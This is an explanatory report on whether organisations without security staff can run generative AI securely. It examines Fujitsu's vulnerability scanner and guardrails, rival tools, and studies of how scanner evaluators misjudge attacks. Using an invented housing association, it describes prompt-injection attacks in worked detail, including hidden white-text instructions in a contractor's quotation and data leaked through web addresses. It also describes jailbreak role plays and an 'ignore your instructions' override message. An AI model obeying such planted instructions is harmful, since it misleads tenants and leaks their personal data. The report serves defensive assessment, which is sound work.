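# Can non-experts operate generative AI securely? Automated scanners, generated guardrails and what they leave to the operator

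## What must an organisation decide when it runs generative AI without security staff?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Most text systems use a large language model, a program that developers first train on vast amounts of writing to continue a piece of text, and then train to answer questions and follow instructions. Organisations use these models to answer customers, search their own files and, increasingly, do small jobs such as making bookings. The operator is the organisation that sets up such a system for its staff or customers, or the person within it who does the setup.

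Many operators employ nobody trained in computer security or machine learning. The person in charge may be good at general IT, such as managing email accounts and backups, but still be a non-expert in securing generative AI. Software companies now sell these operators scanners, which automatically attack a system and report which attacks succeeded, and guardrails, which filter the model's inputs and outputs. Some sellers claim that these tools let a non-expert run generative AI securely. Judging that claim requires knowing which decisions someone must still make when using the tools, and those decisions depend first on what the system can access.

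### Three deployments

A purchased chatbot is the simplest case. The organisation subscribes to a ready-made product, perhaps adds a few lines about tone and opening hours, and puts it on a website or gives it to staff. The chatbot answers from what the model learned in training and what the user types. It has no access to the organisation's files.

A document assistant does have that access, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the organisation's documents into passages, finds the passages closest in meaning to each question, and pastes them into the model's input with the question. The model then writes its answer from that text.

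An agent can also act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a function's name and inputs, and ordinary software carries it out by sending an email, changing a record or paying an invoice.

An organisation cannot reliably tell which of these it has from how it acquired the system. According to the market researcher IDC (2026), the small and medium firms that get results from AI tend to switch it on inside software they already use, such as their accounting software or customer database. A customer database holds customer records, so a firm that feels it is buying a chatbot may have a document assistant from the first day, and an agent if the feature can also edit those records.

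An invented example illustrates the differences. A housing association has 30 staff and rents out about 900 homes. Its office manager looks after both the computers and the payroll. The association puts an assistant on its website that answers tenants' questions from internal files (the tenancy handbook, the repairs policy, contractors' price lists and several years of correspondence). The assistant can also book repairs in the contractors' calendar. Tenants and contractors send in letters, photographs and quotations, which are stored in the same files. The assistant is therefore an agent, though the association would probably call it a chatbot.

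### How common the situation is

Most surveys of small firms measure employees' use of public tools such as ChatGPT for work, rather than the use of systems the firm runs itself. The employer cannot set the permissions of these public tools and often does not know that employees are using them.

The American insurer Nationwide (2026) announced in September that businesses were adopting AI faster than they were writing rules for it. According to the business site Under30CEO, about 60% of owners of small and mid-sized companies said their staff use public AI tools, but 36% had a written policy on AI use and 27% had rules on what data staff may enter. Only a quarter said they check AI output before acting on it. Edelman Intelligence conducted the interviews online in July 2026, but Under30CEO doesn't give the sample size. For the previous edition of its cybersecurity survey, Nationwide (2024)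 interviewed 400 owners of small businesses, 400 owners of mid-sized ones and 400 insurance agents, though the 2026 sample may differ. Nationwide also sells cyber insurance, so it has a reason to publicise gaps.

Workers give a similar account. KVIA's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information into personal* (2026) describes a July survey of 500 employed American adults, which a law firm commissioned. Of these workers, 38% admitted to putting some kind of work information into a personal AI account, 11.8% had entered customer or client information, and 35.8% said their employer had a clear written policy. The policy figure is close to the one the owners gave Nationwide, although the workers came from employers of every size.

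The best recent figures on organisations that build or run their own AI come from an October study by Pax8, a marketplace through which IT service companies buy software for small firms. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that, of the small and medium businesses already engaged with AI, 67% had built at least one AI solution now in regular use, 52% were developing automated workflows that connect AI to other systems, and 46% were building or testing agents. In the United States, 81% had built something. Of those builders, 36% had a formal review process and another 41% reviewed consistently but wrote nothing down. TechRadar's *Most small businesses aren't reviewing their own AI usage properly* gives lower British figures from the same study, with 54% having built something and 23% of those having a formal review process.

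These percentages should be read with caution. They leave out firms that do not use AI, and "built an AI solution" can mean almost anything. Pax8 also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it launched a system for governing AI in small firms within days of the study. In the launch release, Pax8 (2026) put the share of firms that had built an AI solution at 71% and the share that had recently discovered unapproved AI at 47%, compared with 67% and 35% in the October study. The two sets may draw on different countries or quarters, but a twelve-point gap on what looks like the same question is a reason to treat all of these numbers as rough.

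A survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the pollster Ipsos points to much less automation. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that half of all workers at small businesses use AI, but only 6% of those users automate workflows with minimal human involvement, while 64% mainly draft, summarise and brainstorm. The two findings can both be true because Pax8 counts firms and this survey counts workers. If one employee connects a model to the booking system, Pax8 counts the whole firm as a builder, even if everyone else only drafts emails.

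None of these figures counts the organisations that run a document assistant or an agent with no security staff, so the evidence is indirect. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reports that nearly a quarter of the 400 American small-business leaders in an earlier Pax8 survey named lack of internal expertise as their top barrier to adopting AI, and IDC found that a third of small and medium firms cite a lack of IT staff of any kind. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives at large and small firms, found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Together, these results suggest that many other organisations are in the housing association's position.

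### What can go wrong

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text themselves. For example, a tenant of the housing association might write that the repairs policy changed this morning, that every fault now counts as an emergency, and that the assistant should book a plumber for tonight. The assistant may book the plumber even though nothing in the files supports the tenant's claims.

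In the hidden form, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the model will read later. Suppose a dishonest contractor emails a quotation with an extra line in white letters on a white page. The line instructs any AI system that reads it to recommend this contractor for all boiler work and to copy the tenant's phone number into the booking note. The office manager files the quotation. Weeks later, a tenant asks about a cold radiator. The software retrieves the quotation because it mentions boilers, and the line enters the model's input. Neither the tenant nor the office manager sees anything odd. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a chatbot platform for small firms, covers both forms of the attack and lists two likely results, that the model overrides the firm's business rules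 or that it discloses sensitive information.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer or operator has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon or, on the association's website, an insulting poem about the landlord. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injection because attackers use many of the same tricks for both. The practical difference for the operator is that model developers already train their models to refuse requests for weapons, but have never seen the association's repairs policy. A model that very reliably refuses requests for weapons may still offer free plumbing that the policy doesn't allow.

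Data leakage happens when information reaches someone who should not have it, and it often needs no attacker. An employee might paste a tenant's medical letter into a public chatbot, or a tenant might ask the association's assistant why the repair next door took so long and get an answer drawn from a file about the neighbour's rent arrears. Agents can also leak data in a less obvious way. The technology chief of the AI company Ravical points out in a TechRadar opinion piece, *The biggest AI security risk is doing nothing* (2026), that an agent with web access can put company data into a search query or a web address. If an agent follows hidden instructions to open a page whose address ends in a tenant's phone number, the website's owner can find the number in the server's records, even if the page is blank.

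Excessive permissions, which let a system read or do more than its task requires, make each of these worse. The association's assistant needs to add a booking to a calendar, but if the office manager connected it with her own account because that was quickest, it can also cancel other people's bookings and change their addresses. An assistant that searches the whole drive can also expose old file-sharing mistakes, such as a salary spreadsheet that anyone in the office could open but nobody had found.

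According to Ravical, the worst combination is a system that takes in untrusted material, can reach sensitive information, and can act on the outside world, which the field already calls the lethal trifecta. The association's assistant came to meet all three conditions gradually, as reasonable features were added for convenience.

### Why a patch does not settle it

Ordinary software has long had similar flaws. On a badly written website, a visitor could type a database command into the surname box and the database would run it. Programmers learned to fix this properly by using the separate channels that databases offer for commands and data. When the program sends the surname through the data channel, the database stores it and never executes it, whatever it contains.

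A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the passages from the files and the tenant's question as one sequence of text. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions. This helps a good deal, but the model learns only a tendency, which holds most of the time and can be overcome by clever enough phrasing. There is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can train a model against a known attack so that the attack and its close variants fail more often, but an attacker can then reword it, translate it or spread it over two documents.

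The experiment by Xie and colleagues gives some idea of how much the set-up matters. An Australian sports retailer used their platform to build a customer-support chatbot. The researchers sent it 250 genuine customer queries and 250 injection attempts, adapted from an existing collection to suit the shop. With no defences, the three models they tried intercepted between one and three of the 250 attacks (0.4% to 1.2%). With a page of written instructions on how to recognise an attack, the models intercepted at least 99.6%.

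The experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that the same model can be almost defenceless or fairly robust against familiar attacks depending on its set-up instructions, which in a small organisation the operator or the supplier writes. It does not show that a page of instructions solves the problem. Xie and colleagues had refined the wording by testing it repeatedly against known patterns of attack. The instructions tell the model to judge what the user typed, so the result bears mainly on direct injection, and Xie and colleagues write that fixed instructions are poorly suited to subtle attacks inside retrieved documents. They also counted interceptions rather than harm, so an undefended model that ignored an attack and answered the customer normally would presumably be recorded as a miss. None of the three models tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Ministral-3B) is among the strongest of late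 2026.

The operator cannot count on the model to refuse every attack, so the remaining choices are how to limit what a successful attack can do and how to notice one quickly.

### The decisions

The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM advise firms to begin with an inventory of where they use AI, what data each system can reach, and where it can take or influence action, according to Professional Security's *AI round-up*. The Ravical author asks much the same questions, and also asks where the input comes from and when a person must approve the output. Together with the choices that come up once a system is running, these give a small operator seven decisions to make. The table applies them to the housing association, as if it had stopped at each deployment in turn.

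| Decision | Purchased chatbot | Document assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data may it read? | What users type; the supplier's terms settle what happens to it afterwards | Handbook and repairs policy, but not correspondence or arrears | The same, plus free slots in the contractors' calendar |
| Which actions may it take? | Replying | Replying; opening links or searching the web only if someone has a reason for it | Adding one booking; no cancelling, no changes of address |
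| Who may use it? | Any visitor | Any visitor for published policy, staff for case files | Tenants who have proved who they are, for their own home |
| What should it block? | Abuse, legal advice | Also other people's personal details | Also bookings outside the repairs policy |
| What should it log? | Conversations, if the supplier allows it | Also which documents went into each answer | Also every action, with the request that led to it |
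| When to retest? | When the supplier changes the model | Also when staff add a folder | Also when anyone adds a tool or widens a permission |
| When to switch it off? | When it gives harmful answers | When it reveals a private record | When it makes bookings nobody can explain |

The decision in the first row is usually harder than it looks. An assistant often connects to the files through a single account, and it can use everything that account can open to answer anyone. The association never sorted its files with outsiders in mind, so somebody has to go through the correspondence folder, or leave it out and accept that the assistant will have no information about ongoing cases.

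An organisation that lets an assistant take actions must decide how many it can take and how much it can spend. One unnecessary plumber's visit costs the association a call-out fee, but forty in a night would use up a month's repairs budget and leave real emergencies waiting. A limit of one booking per home per day would prevent most of that, and requiring a person to approve anything above a certain price would prevent more. The office manager has to choose these limits, and if she sets them too low, she will spend all day approving bookings, which is the job she wanted the assistant to take over.

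The organisation must decide who may use the model. A website visitor who says she lives in Flat 12 may be the tenant, the tenant's former partner or a stranger, and the model cannot reliably tell which from what she types. This makes no difference for questions about the handbook, but it matters a great deal for a booking that reveals when somebody will be at home.

When an organisation decides what to block, it also decides which mistakes to accept. A rule that refuses any message about dangerous substances would also refuse a tenant who reports a smell of gas. Only someone who knows what tenants write about will anticipate that problem.

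The association would need logs to work out whether a strange booking was caused by a confused tenant or by the white text in a quotation. The logs will also fill up with tenants' illnesses, debts and family troubles, and keeping them all indefinitely would create another sensitive archive. An organisation that decides to log must therefore also decide how long to keep the records and who may read them.

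Retesting is easy to forget because the change that calls for it may come from outside the association. The supplier can replace the model behind the assistant without the association changing anything, and instructions that worked well with the old model may work less well with the new one. Additions to the files count as changes too, because the model may later read any quotation a contractor sends in.

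It is best to decide in advance how to switch the assistant off, because the need tends to arise at an inconvenient time. In the Nationwide survey, only 35% of owners said they had a current plan for handling an incident of any kind. Suppose the association's assistant starts sending plumbers to the wrong addresses on a Friday evening in January, when the office manager is at home. If only the supplier can disable the assistant, and its help desk opens on Monday, the bookings continue all weekend. If the manager can disable it herself, tenants without heating need another way to report the fault. The association therefore has to keep a staffed telephone line, or at least an answering service, even though it may have bought the assistant to replace one.

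## What do tools that promise to make these decisions automatically do?

Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, has developed a tool that it says does much of this work for the operator. According to the product page, *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails*, the tool "enables even non-experts to operate generative AI securely". It combines a scanner with a guardrail that blocks the kinds of attack that worked in the scan.

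Fujitsu developed both tools with Ben-Gurion University in Israel. It announced them in December 2024 as part of a package that also included AI agents for defending ordinary company networks. In the launch release, Fujitsu (2024) presented the whole package as suitable for IT administrators and operations staff without security expertise.

### From scan to rule

In Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025), an interview with four of the researchers, Omer Hofman explains that users start by choosing a model on the scanner's screen. The model can be a well-known one such as GPT-4o or one the organisation has developed itself.

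This choice matters for the housing association because its assistant is more than a model. If the office manager picks GPT-4o from a list, she presumably learns how GPT-4o behaves on its own, but nothing about how the assistant handles white text in a quotation or whether it makes a booking for the wrong flat. Fujitsu also offers automatic testing of finished applications, according to its *Automating Security Operations with AI*. Somebody then has to connect the scanner to the application, preferably with a copy of the calendar so that test bookings don't send out real plumbers.

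The scanner sends the model a set of prepared attacks. Some are blunt, such as a message, supposedly from an administrator, telling the model to ignore its instructions and display the customer list. In a subtler example from Hofman, the user asks the model to play a grandmother who reads out British names until the user falls asleep, and the model answers with Arthur, Beatrice and Emily. These common names are harmless, but Hofman warns that similar techniques could draw out confidential information.

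The scanner also adapts its attacks by choosing the next prompt based on the model's reply, which Fujitsu calls adaptive prompting. Human attackers do much the same when they ask directly and, after a refusal, put the request inside a story. Kojima (2025), a senior research director at Fujitsu, adds in *生成AI時代の新たなリスクに対応する“AIトラストとセキュリティ”技術* that the scanner can analyse attacks that unfold over a conversation, which were previously hard to detect.

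An evaluator must then decide whether each attack worked, which can be difficult. In the grandmother example, the names Arthur, Beatrice and Emily are a leak only if they belong to tenants rather than to characters in a bedtime story, and an evaluator without the tenant list cannot tell which. Fujitsu's scanner displays the results on a dashboard, including the attack success rate and severity.

According to Kojima, generative AI then explains the weaknesses in plain language so that non-experts can easily understand their impact. The claim about non-experts is most plausible at this step, because language models are good at rewriting technical findings for ordinary readers. The office manager could learn that her assistant gives out names when a user asks for a bedtime story. She would still have to work out how serious that is, which depends on whose names are in the files.

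Finally, software writes rules to match the weaknesses in the report, and the guardrail applies them. The guardrail sits outside the model, so nobody has to retrain or alter it. In Hofman's demonstration, a user asks for the main components of the explosive TNT, supposedly for research. An unprotected model might answer, but the guardrail blocks the question.

Fujitsu's descriptions differ on who approves a rule. On the product page, Fujitsu says the tool applies the rules automatically. In the launch release, Fujitsu limits this to malicious prompts "deemed to require action", without saying who decides this. The tool is also part of Enterprise AI Factory, a packaged AI platform. On that platform's page, Fujitsu says in one place that the software suggests rules and in another that it generates and applies them.

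For a non-expert, the most important detail in this sequence may be whether the software suggests rules or applies them unasked. The office manager may not understand the suggestions she has to judge, but if the software applies the rules without asking her, nobody checks whether they also stop tenants from reporting a smell of gas.

It is also unclear how much the rules help against the dishonest contractor, whose instructions arrive in a stored file. Most of Fujitsu's descriptions concern malicious prompts from users. At launch, the company planned to cover weaknesses specific to retrieval-augmented generation later. It has since developed separate tools for poisoned documents, including one that hides the keywords attackers add to a file to raise its rank in search results. An operator with a document assistant therefore has to know that poisoned files are a separate problem and ask whether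 the scanner covers them.

The sequence makes only one of the housing association's seven decisions, what to block, and only for the kinds of attack the scanner tries. It also makes retesting much easier, because the office manager can repeat the scan after every change. Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a self-report under an international scheme, describes using the scanner both before a model goes into service and during operation. But someone still has to choose which files the assistant may open, how many plumbers it may book and who can switch it off. Oren Rachmil, another of the researchers, mentions work on restricting what a model reveals according to the user's role, which would help with deciding who may use what, though the association would still have to define the roles.

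### What the 7,700 vulnerabilities are

Fujitsu advertises the scanner's coverage as a single number, which rose from over 3,500 at the launch in December 2024 to over 7,700 by April 2025. Fujitsu's blog post *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026) gives it as over 9,000. The product page still lists 7,700, and Fujitsu's overview of its security technology still listed 3,500 in July 2026.

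Sources also differ on what is being counted. In July 2025, Hofman cited over 7,000 malicious prompts and 25 attack types, while Kojima's slides from the same month cite over 7,700 kinds of vulnerability. A promotional article on TechRepublic describes 7,700 "attack vectors" across 25 attack types. The totals are so close that they probably all refer to the same set of prompts, with about 300 for each attack type.

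A prompt is one message to the model, and an attack type is a method, such as role play. A weakness is whatever in the system allows an attack to work, and a single weakness can let hundreds of prompts through.

In the security firm NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the consultant Tanguy Snoeck builds a practice chatbot that can fetch documents and send email, and deliberately leaves a flaw in it. Only an administrator should be able to use those functions, but the chatbot relies on the model to refuse everyone else instead of checking permissions in code.

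Snoeck attacked the chatbot with promptfoo, an open-source scanner. Its users choose plugins, which generate malicious requests aimed at a particular type of weakness, and strategies, which set how the scanner delivers those requests. He chose three plugins, all for access rights. Judging by his percentages, he ran 15 tests. Two succeeded, including one that the evaluator had missed and he found by hand. When he added a strategy that keeps trying new versions of a request, four of the 15 succeeded.

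All of these successful requests exploited the same flaw, which a few lines of code could fix by checking the user's access rights before fetching a document. If Snoeck had sent each request in ten different styles, the resulting 150 prompts would still have revealed only one weakness.

In ordinary software, a vulnerability usually means a specific fault in particular versions of a program, and the public CVE list gives each one a number. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, checks AI software against more than 1,600 of these entries, according to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026). For this check, the scanner only has to identify the program and its version correctly, and Tencent's team distinguishes it from checks in which a language model has to interpret what it reads. An update normally removes such a fault for good. Most of Fujitsu's "over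 9,000 known vulnerabilities" are probably prompts rather than faults of this kind, and no such patch exists for them.

The mix of prompts also affects the score. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 attacks, 40 of which ask for phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). If 30 of those 40 succeed, along with 10 of the other 960, the overall attack success rate is only 4%, even though the model wrote a phishing email three out of every four times it was asked.

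Fujitsu found a similar pattern when it scanned DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. TechRepublic reports that the overall attack success rate was low but the results for malware and phishing were worrying, and warns that general rates can create a false sense of security. For the housing association, how its assistant handles information about tenants' arrears is a much greater concern than whether tenants will use it to write malware, but no supplier's standard prompts would mention those arrears.

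Describing coverage properly therefore takes more than counting prompts. In a presentation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute, 大塚 (2026) divides a security evaluation into five parts: the attacker's assumed abilities, the attacker's knowledge of the target, the attack tools, how success is judged, and the planning of adaptive attacks. The number of prompts describes at most the tools. It leaves out, for instance, whether the simulated attacker knows what a regular contractor knows, such as what a normal quotation looks like and that the office files every one it receives.

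### Who the tool is for

In the July 2025 interview, Rachmil said the scanner was meant for a wide range of people and organisations that develop and operate systems using language models, "especially application developers". A developer may have no security training and so count as a non-expert. But a developer can connect the scanner to an application and add the missing check when it reports a flaw like Snoeck's, while the office manager probably can't do either.

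Fujitsu's other material is aimed more at specialists. Fujitsu lists corporate security departments and system administrators among the target users, along with customers of its AI services. The March 2026 blog post is written for chief information security officers, the executives in charge of a company's security. Fujitsu advises them to secure the most important uses first, give each agent only the access it needs, connect AI tools to their existing monitoring systems, and keep auditing and testing. It presents the scanner as one aid within a security programme they already run.

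When Fujitsu does address non-specialists, it tends to supply its own staff as well. In January 2026, Fujitsu (2026) announced the platform that later housed the scanner and guardrails, and said that automatic rules would make AI reliable "even for non-specialists". The offer includes services from installation to advanced operation. In July, Fujitsu (2026) announced a version for banks, due in March 2027, with support from planning to daily operation. The claim about non-experts is easier to believe when a bank's staff can ask a Fujitsu engineer what a rule means than when a housing association has obtained the tool alone and has nobody to ask.

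Fujitsu also keeps experts involved when it looks for flaws in ordinary software. マイナビニュース's *攻撃者視点で悪用可能な脆弱性を特定。富士通がOpenAIの技術を活用したAI診断を提供* (2026) describes a service, launched in November, in which AI does most of the testing and Fujitsu's specialists check the results and order further tests. Fujitsu tests again after the customer makes repairs. The comparison is loose because the flaws are of a different kind, but Fujitsu designed the service for organisations that struggle to find security staff, and it provides its own specialists to help them.

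### What anyone outside Fujitsu has shown

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the tool in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD's entry, *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, consists largely of Fujitsu's own claims, including the one about non-experts. The OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue, though a buyer could easily mistake the listing for approval. In June 2026 the entry had no use cases.

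Field trials would be better evidence. Fujitsu announced that a trial with Cohere, an AI company, would begin in December 2024, but in July 2026 Fujitsu still listed it under "Case Studies" with the words "will commence". In the July 2025 interview, the researcher Hirotaka Kokubo said upcoming trials with customers would establish what functions and performance the wider security package needed. No results from any of these trials appear to be public. Cohere and Fujitsu jointly developed Takane, Fujitsu's main language model, so a favorable report from Cohere would come from a business partner.

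Outsiders cannot immediately try the tool either. Fujitsu's research portal, *Free access to APIs and web applications of our technology*, lists the scanner and guardrails among the technologies available on request.

The DeepSeek results suggest that the scanner can find weaknesses that an average would hide, although Fujitsu's own laboratory ran that test. They don't show that a non-expert who uses the tool ends up with a safer system. To find out, someone could give the tool to a few dozen office managers, have each set up an assistant like the housing association's, and hire professionals to attack those assistants. For comparison, the professionals could also attack assistants set up without the tool and others set up by security staff.

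The developers of chakoshi, a rival Japanese guardrail, did test it on people at work, though on a narrower question. They report, in material published by the Japanese public research agency NEDO, that users worked as accurately and quickly with the guardrail as without it. They also offer a public trial version.

### How much other tools decide

Most other tools cover only part of Fujitsu's sequence. Among the open-source scanners, garak runs from a command line, while PyRIT is a set of programming components that users assemble into their own tests. Both are free and flexible, and suit people who already know what they want to test.

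Even then, the results may be unreliable. Vainshtein (2025), who leads Fujitsu's European research on trust in generative AI, compared garak and PyRIT with two other open-source tools, Giskard and CyberSecEval. He told a conference of security professionals that his measurements showed key gaps in the tools' ability to detect attacks. Fujitsu has a competing product, so independent measurements would carry more weight.

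Promptfoo automates more of the work. One language model writes attacks to suit the application, another grades the replies and generates an explanation, and the user reads the results on a web page. But the user still chooses the plugins. Snoeck used ones with names such as "bola" (broken object level authorization), and he knew which to pick because he had put the flaw in the application himself.

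Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard is a scanner that operators must themselves secure. The open-source version has no login, and its developers recommend putting a login and a firewall in front of it. Help Net Security points out that the scanner holds the access keys for every model it tests. A non-expert who installed it on a publicly accessible server could end up less secure than before.

Commercial security suites are adding scanners too. In December 2025, Trend Micro (2025) introduced one that tests language models and the applications built on them, then produces an itemised report with recommendations. The customer doesn't have to design the tests, but somebody still has to act on the recommendations.

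Guardrails vary in the same way. With an open-source toolkit such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a developer writes or selects the rules and the software enforces them. Companies now build finished products around such toolkits. In July 2026, the American company F5 announced a commercial guardrail that works with NVIDIA's, according to クラウド Watch's *F5、NVIDIA NeMo Guardrailsと統合したAIセキュリティ「F5 AIガードレール」を発表* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI offer filters alongside the models on their platforms. These are probably the easiest for a small organisation to start with, because the operator mostly chooses which categories of content to block and how strictly.

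| Tool | What the user decides | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| garak, PyRIT | What to test, how to test it and what to do about the results | Sends attacks and scores the replies |
| promptfoo | Which weaknesses to look for and how to deliver the attacks | Writes attacks, judges replies and gives reasons |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Which model does the judging and who can reach the scanner | Checks software versions, inspects agents' add-ons and runs jailbreak tests |
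| Trend Micro's scanner | Which recommendations to carry out | Tests, reports and recommends |
| NeMo Guardrails | The rules | Enforces them |
| Cloud platform filters | Which categories to block and how strictly | Detects and blocks |
| Fujitsu's scanner and guardrails | What to scan and, in some descriptions, which rules to accept | Tests, explains, writes rules and applies them |

When software automates more of these decisions, the supplier's defaults replace choices that the user would otherwise have made. The supplier has already decided which requests count as attacks, usually with a typical customer in mind. A rule against questions about explosives wouldn't hinder a bank, but a quarry's safety officer may need to ask such a question every week.

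## How far can a non-specialist trust a scanner's score?

A scanner's main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define it as follows:

ASR(E) = [E(x₁, M(x₁)) + E(x₂, M(x₂)) + … + E(x_N, M(x_N))] ÷ N

N is the number of attacks, x₁ is the first attack prompt, and M(x₁) is the model's reply to it. E is the evaluator, which outputs 1 if it classifies the attack as successful and 0 if it doesn't. If it outputs 1 for 12 of 100 attacks, the rate is 12%.

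A scanner's score depends on the evaluator as well as the model, so two evaluators that judge the same replies differently will give the same model different scores. An office manager who sees "12%" on a dashboard will probably take it as a fact about her AI assistant, and she can't tell from the number how much of it comes from the evaluator.

### How evaluators go wrong

Text-matching evaluators search the reply for words or patterns, such as "I cannot". They need almost no computing power and always produce the same result for the same reply. About 82% of the evaluators built into garak, the open-source scanner, use fixed rules like these.

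*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a rule that looks for exact text fails. An attack told a model to play a character named ANTI-DAN, and garak's evaluator checked whether the reply contained "ANTI-DAN:". The model played along and began with "ANTI-DAN here!", but the evaluator recorded the attack as a failure because the colon was missing.

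Model-based evaluators use a second language model to judge from the attack and the reply whether the attack worked. They handle unexpected wording much better, but they can misapply their instructions. In another of Brokman's examples, the scanner Giskard prompted a model to explain how to hack a school's computers, and the model refused. Giskard uses a language model to write requirements for a safe reply, and this time it required a way for users to report problems. The refusal didn't include one, so the evaluator counted the attack as successful.

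The missing colon made the model look safer than it was, and the invented requirement made it look less safe. An operator who sees only the total score can't tell which kind of mistake is more common.

### What Fujitsu's researchers measured

Brokman and nine colleagues at Fujitsu ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four language models, using about 5,000 attack prompts. They read 1,045 replies themselves, decided whether each attack had worked, and compared their decisions with the scanners'. All four scanners made notable errors. In the worst case, garak's evaluators were wrong about 37% of successful attacks. Vainshtein, whose conference talk covered the same four tools, is a co-author of the study.

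Brokman and colleagues left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous. This makes their labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the scanners look more accurate than they are, since an evaluator is most likely to misjudge ambiguous replies. The scanners were versions from the second half of 2024, and their developers have updated them since.

In March 2026, Erez and colleagues, another Fujitsu team that again included Hofman and Vainshtein, tested how much the score changes when only the evaluator changes. They ran 25 categories of garak's attacks against three models (Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini), which they set to vary their answers as little as possible. They ran each scan three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Two evaluators then judged the same replies. One was garak's default for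 that category, usually a text-matching rule, and the other was the language model Grok 4.1 with general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. In the category with the most disagreement, they gave opposite verdicts on 97% of replies.

Disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in those 22 categories step by step without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's own evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies and Grok agreed on 89%. The averages hide large differences between types of attack:

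| Type of attack | Garak's own evaluator | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Asking for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Asking the model to play a grandmother | 75.5% | 96.1% |
| Hiding instructions in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Getting the model to repeat its training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Drawing the model into controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |

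For false claims, reversing every verdict would have given an operator far more accurate results. Both evaluators did fairly well on hidden instructions, the housing association's main worry. Garak's rules beat Grok in four categories, so a language model isn't always the better judge. Erez and colleagues also tried a majority vote among three models, which did slightly worse than Grok alone.

Judging the scan results more accurately cost little. Using Grok as the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, and replacing only the few evaluators where the change would help most raised overall accuracy to 81.9% for 15 cents. But a non-expert is unlikely to know that garak's evaluators can be replaced, or which ones to replace.

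Erez and colleagues also gave each score a margin of error. If Grok disagreed with GPT-5.2 on 20% of replies to one type of attack, they allowed 20 points above and below that type's score. The largest margin they report is 33 points either way, so a score of 40% could mean anything from 7% to 73%. This is an outer limit, because the score is off by the full margin only if every mistake is in the same direction. However, by the same rule, Grok's 59.5% accuracy on controversial topics would give a margin of about 40 points, so 33 may not be the worst case.

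All of these accuracy figures depend on the judgments of GPT-5.2, which is itself a language model. To check those judgments, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted an attack as successful and the author had not. The check is reasonable but small, and it relies on one person who helped design the method. GPT-5.2 and Grok may also share errors that a text-matching rule doesn't make, which would inflate Grok's 89%.

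Both papers come from a company with a competing product, and neither tests that product. A buyer could fairly ask Fujitsu for the same table of accuracy by attack type.

Researchers who don't sell scanners have found similar problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila, compared four model-based evaluators with 6,642 human labels and found that the evaluators did only slightly better, on average, than a coin flip. This is much worse than Fujitsu's 89%, but the replies were harder to judge. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so many were harmless replies that this judge had misclassified. The four evaluators were also older, specialised models.

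The Munich team found that evaluators could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, which supports the worry about shared blind spots. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on protecting models in long conversations, reports only moderate agreement between model judges and cautions against treating the success rate measured by any single judge as the truth.

### How the safer system can look worse

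Two numbers describe how well an evaluator works. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successful, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, show how these numbers determine the average score:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

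Suppose the housing association is choosing between two assistants. Assistant A gives in to 20% of attacks and Assistant B to 14%. The evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.63 for both, which corresponds to the worst figure from Brokman and colleagues if it means that garak missed 37% of successful attacks. A refuses in a few words, and the evaluator recognises 95% of its refusals. B refuses politely and at length and repeats part of the request, so the evaluator recognises only 88%. (The true rates and specificities are invented.)

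| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 14% |
| Successes that the evaluator notices | 0.63 × 20% = 12.6% | 0.63 × 14% = 8.8% |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 80% = 4.0% | 0.12 × 86% = 10.3% |
| Score on the dashboard | 16.6% | 19.1% |

The office manager would choose A because of its lower score, although B is safer.

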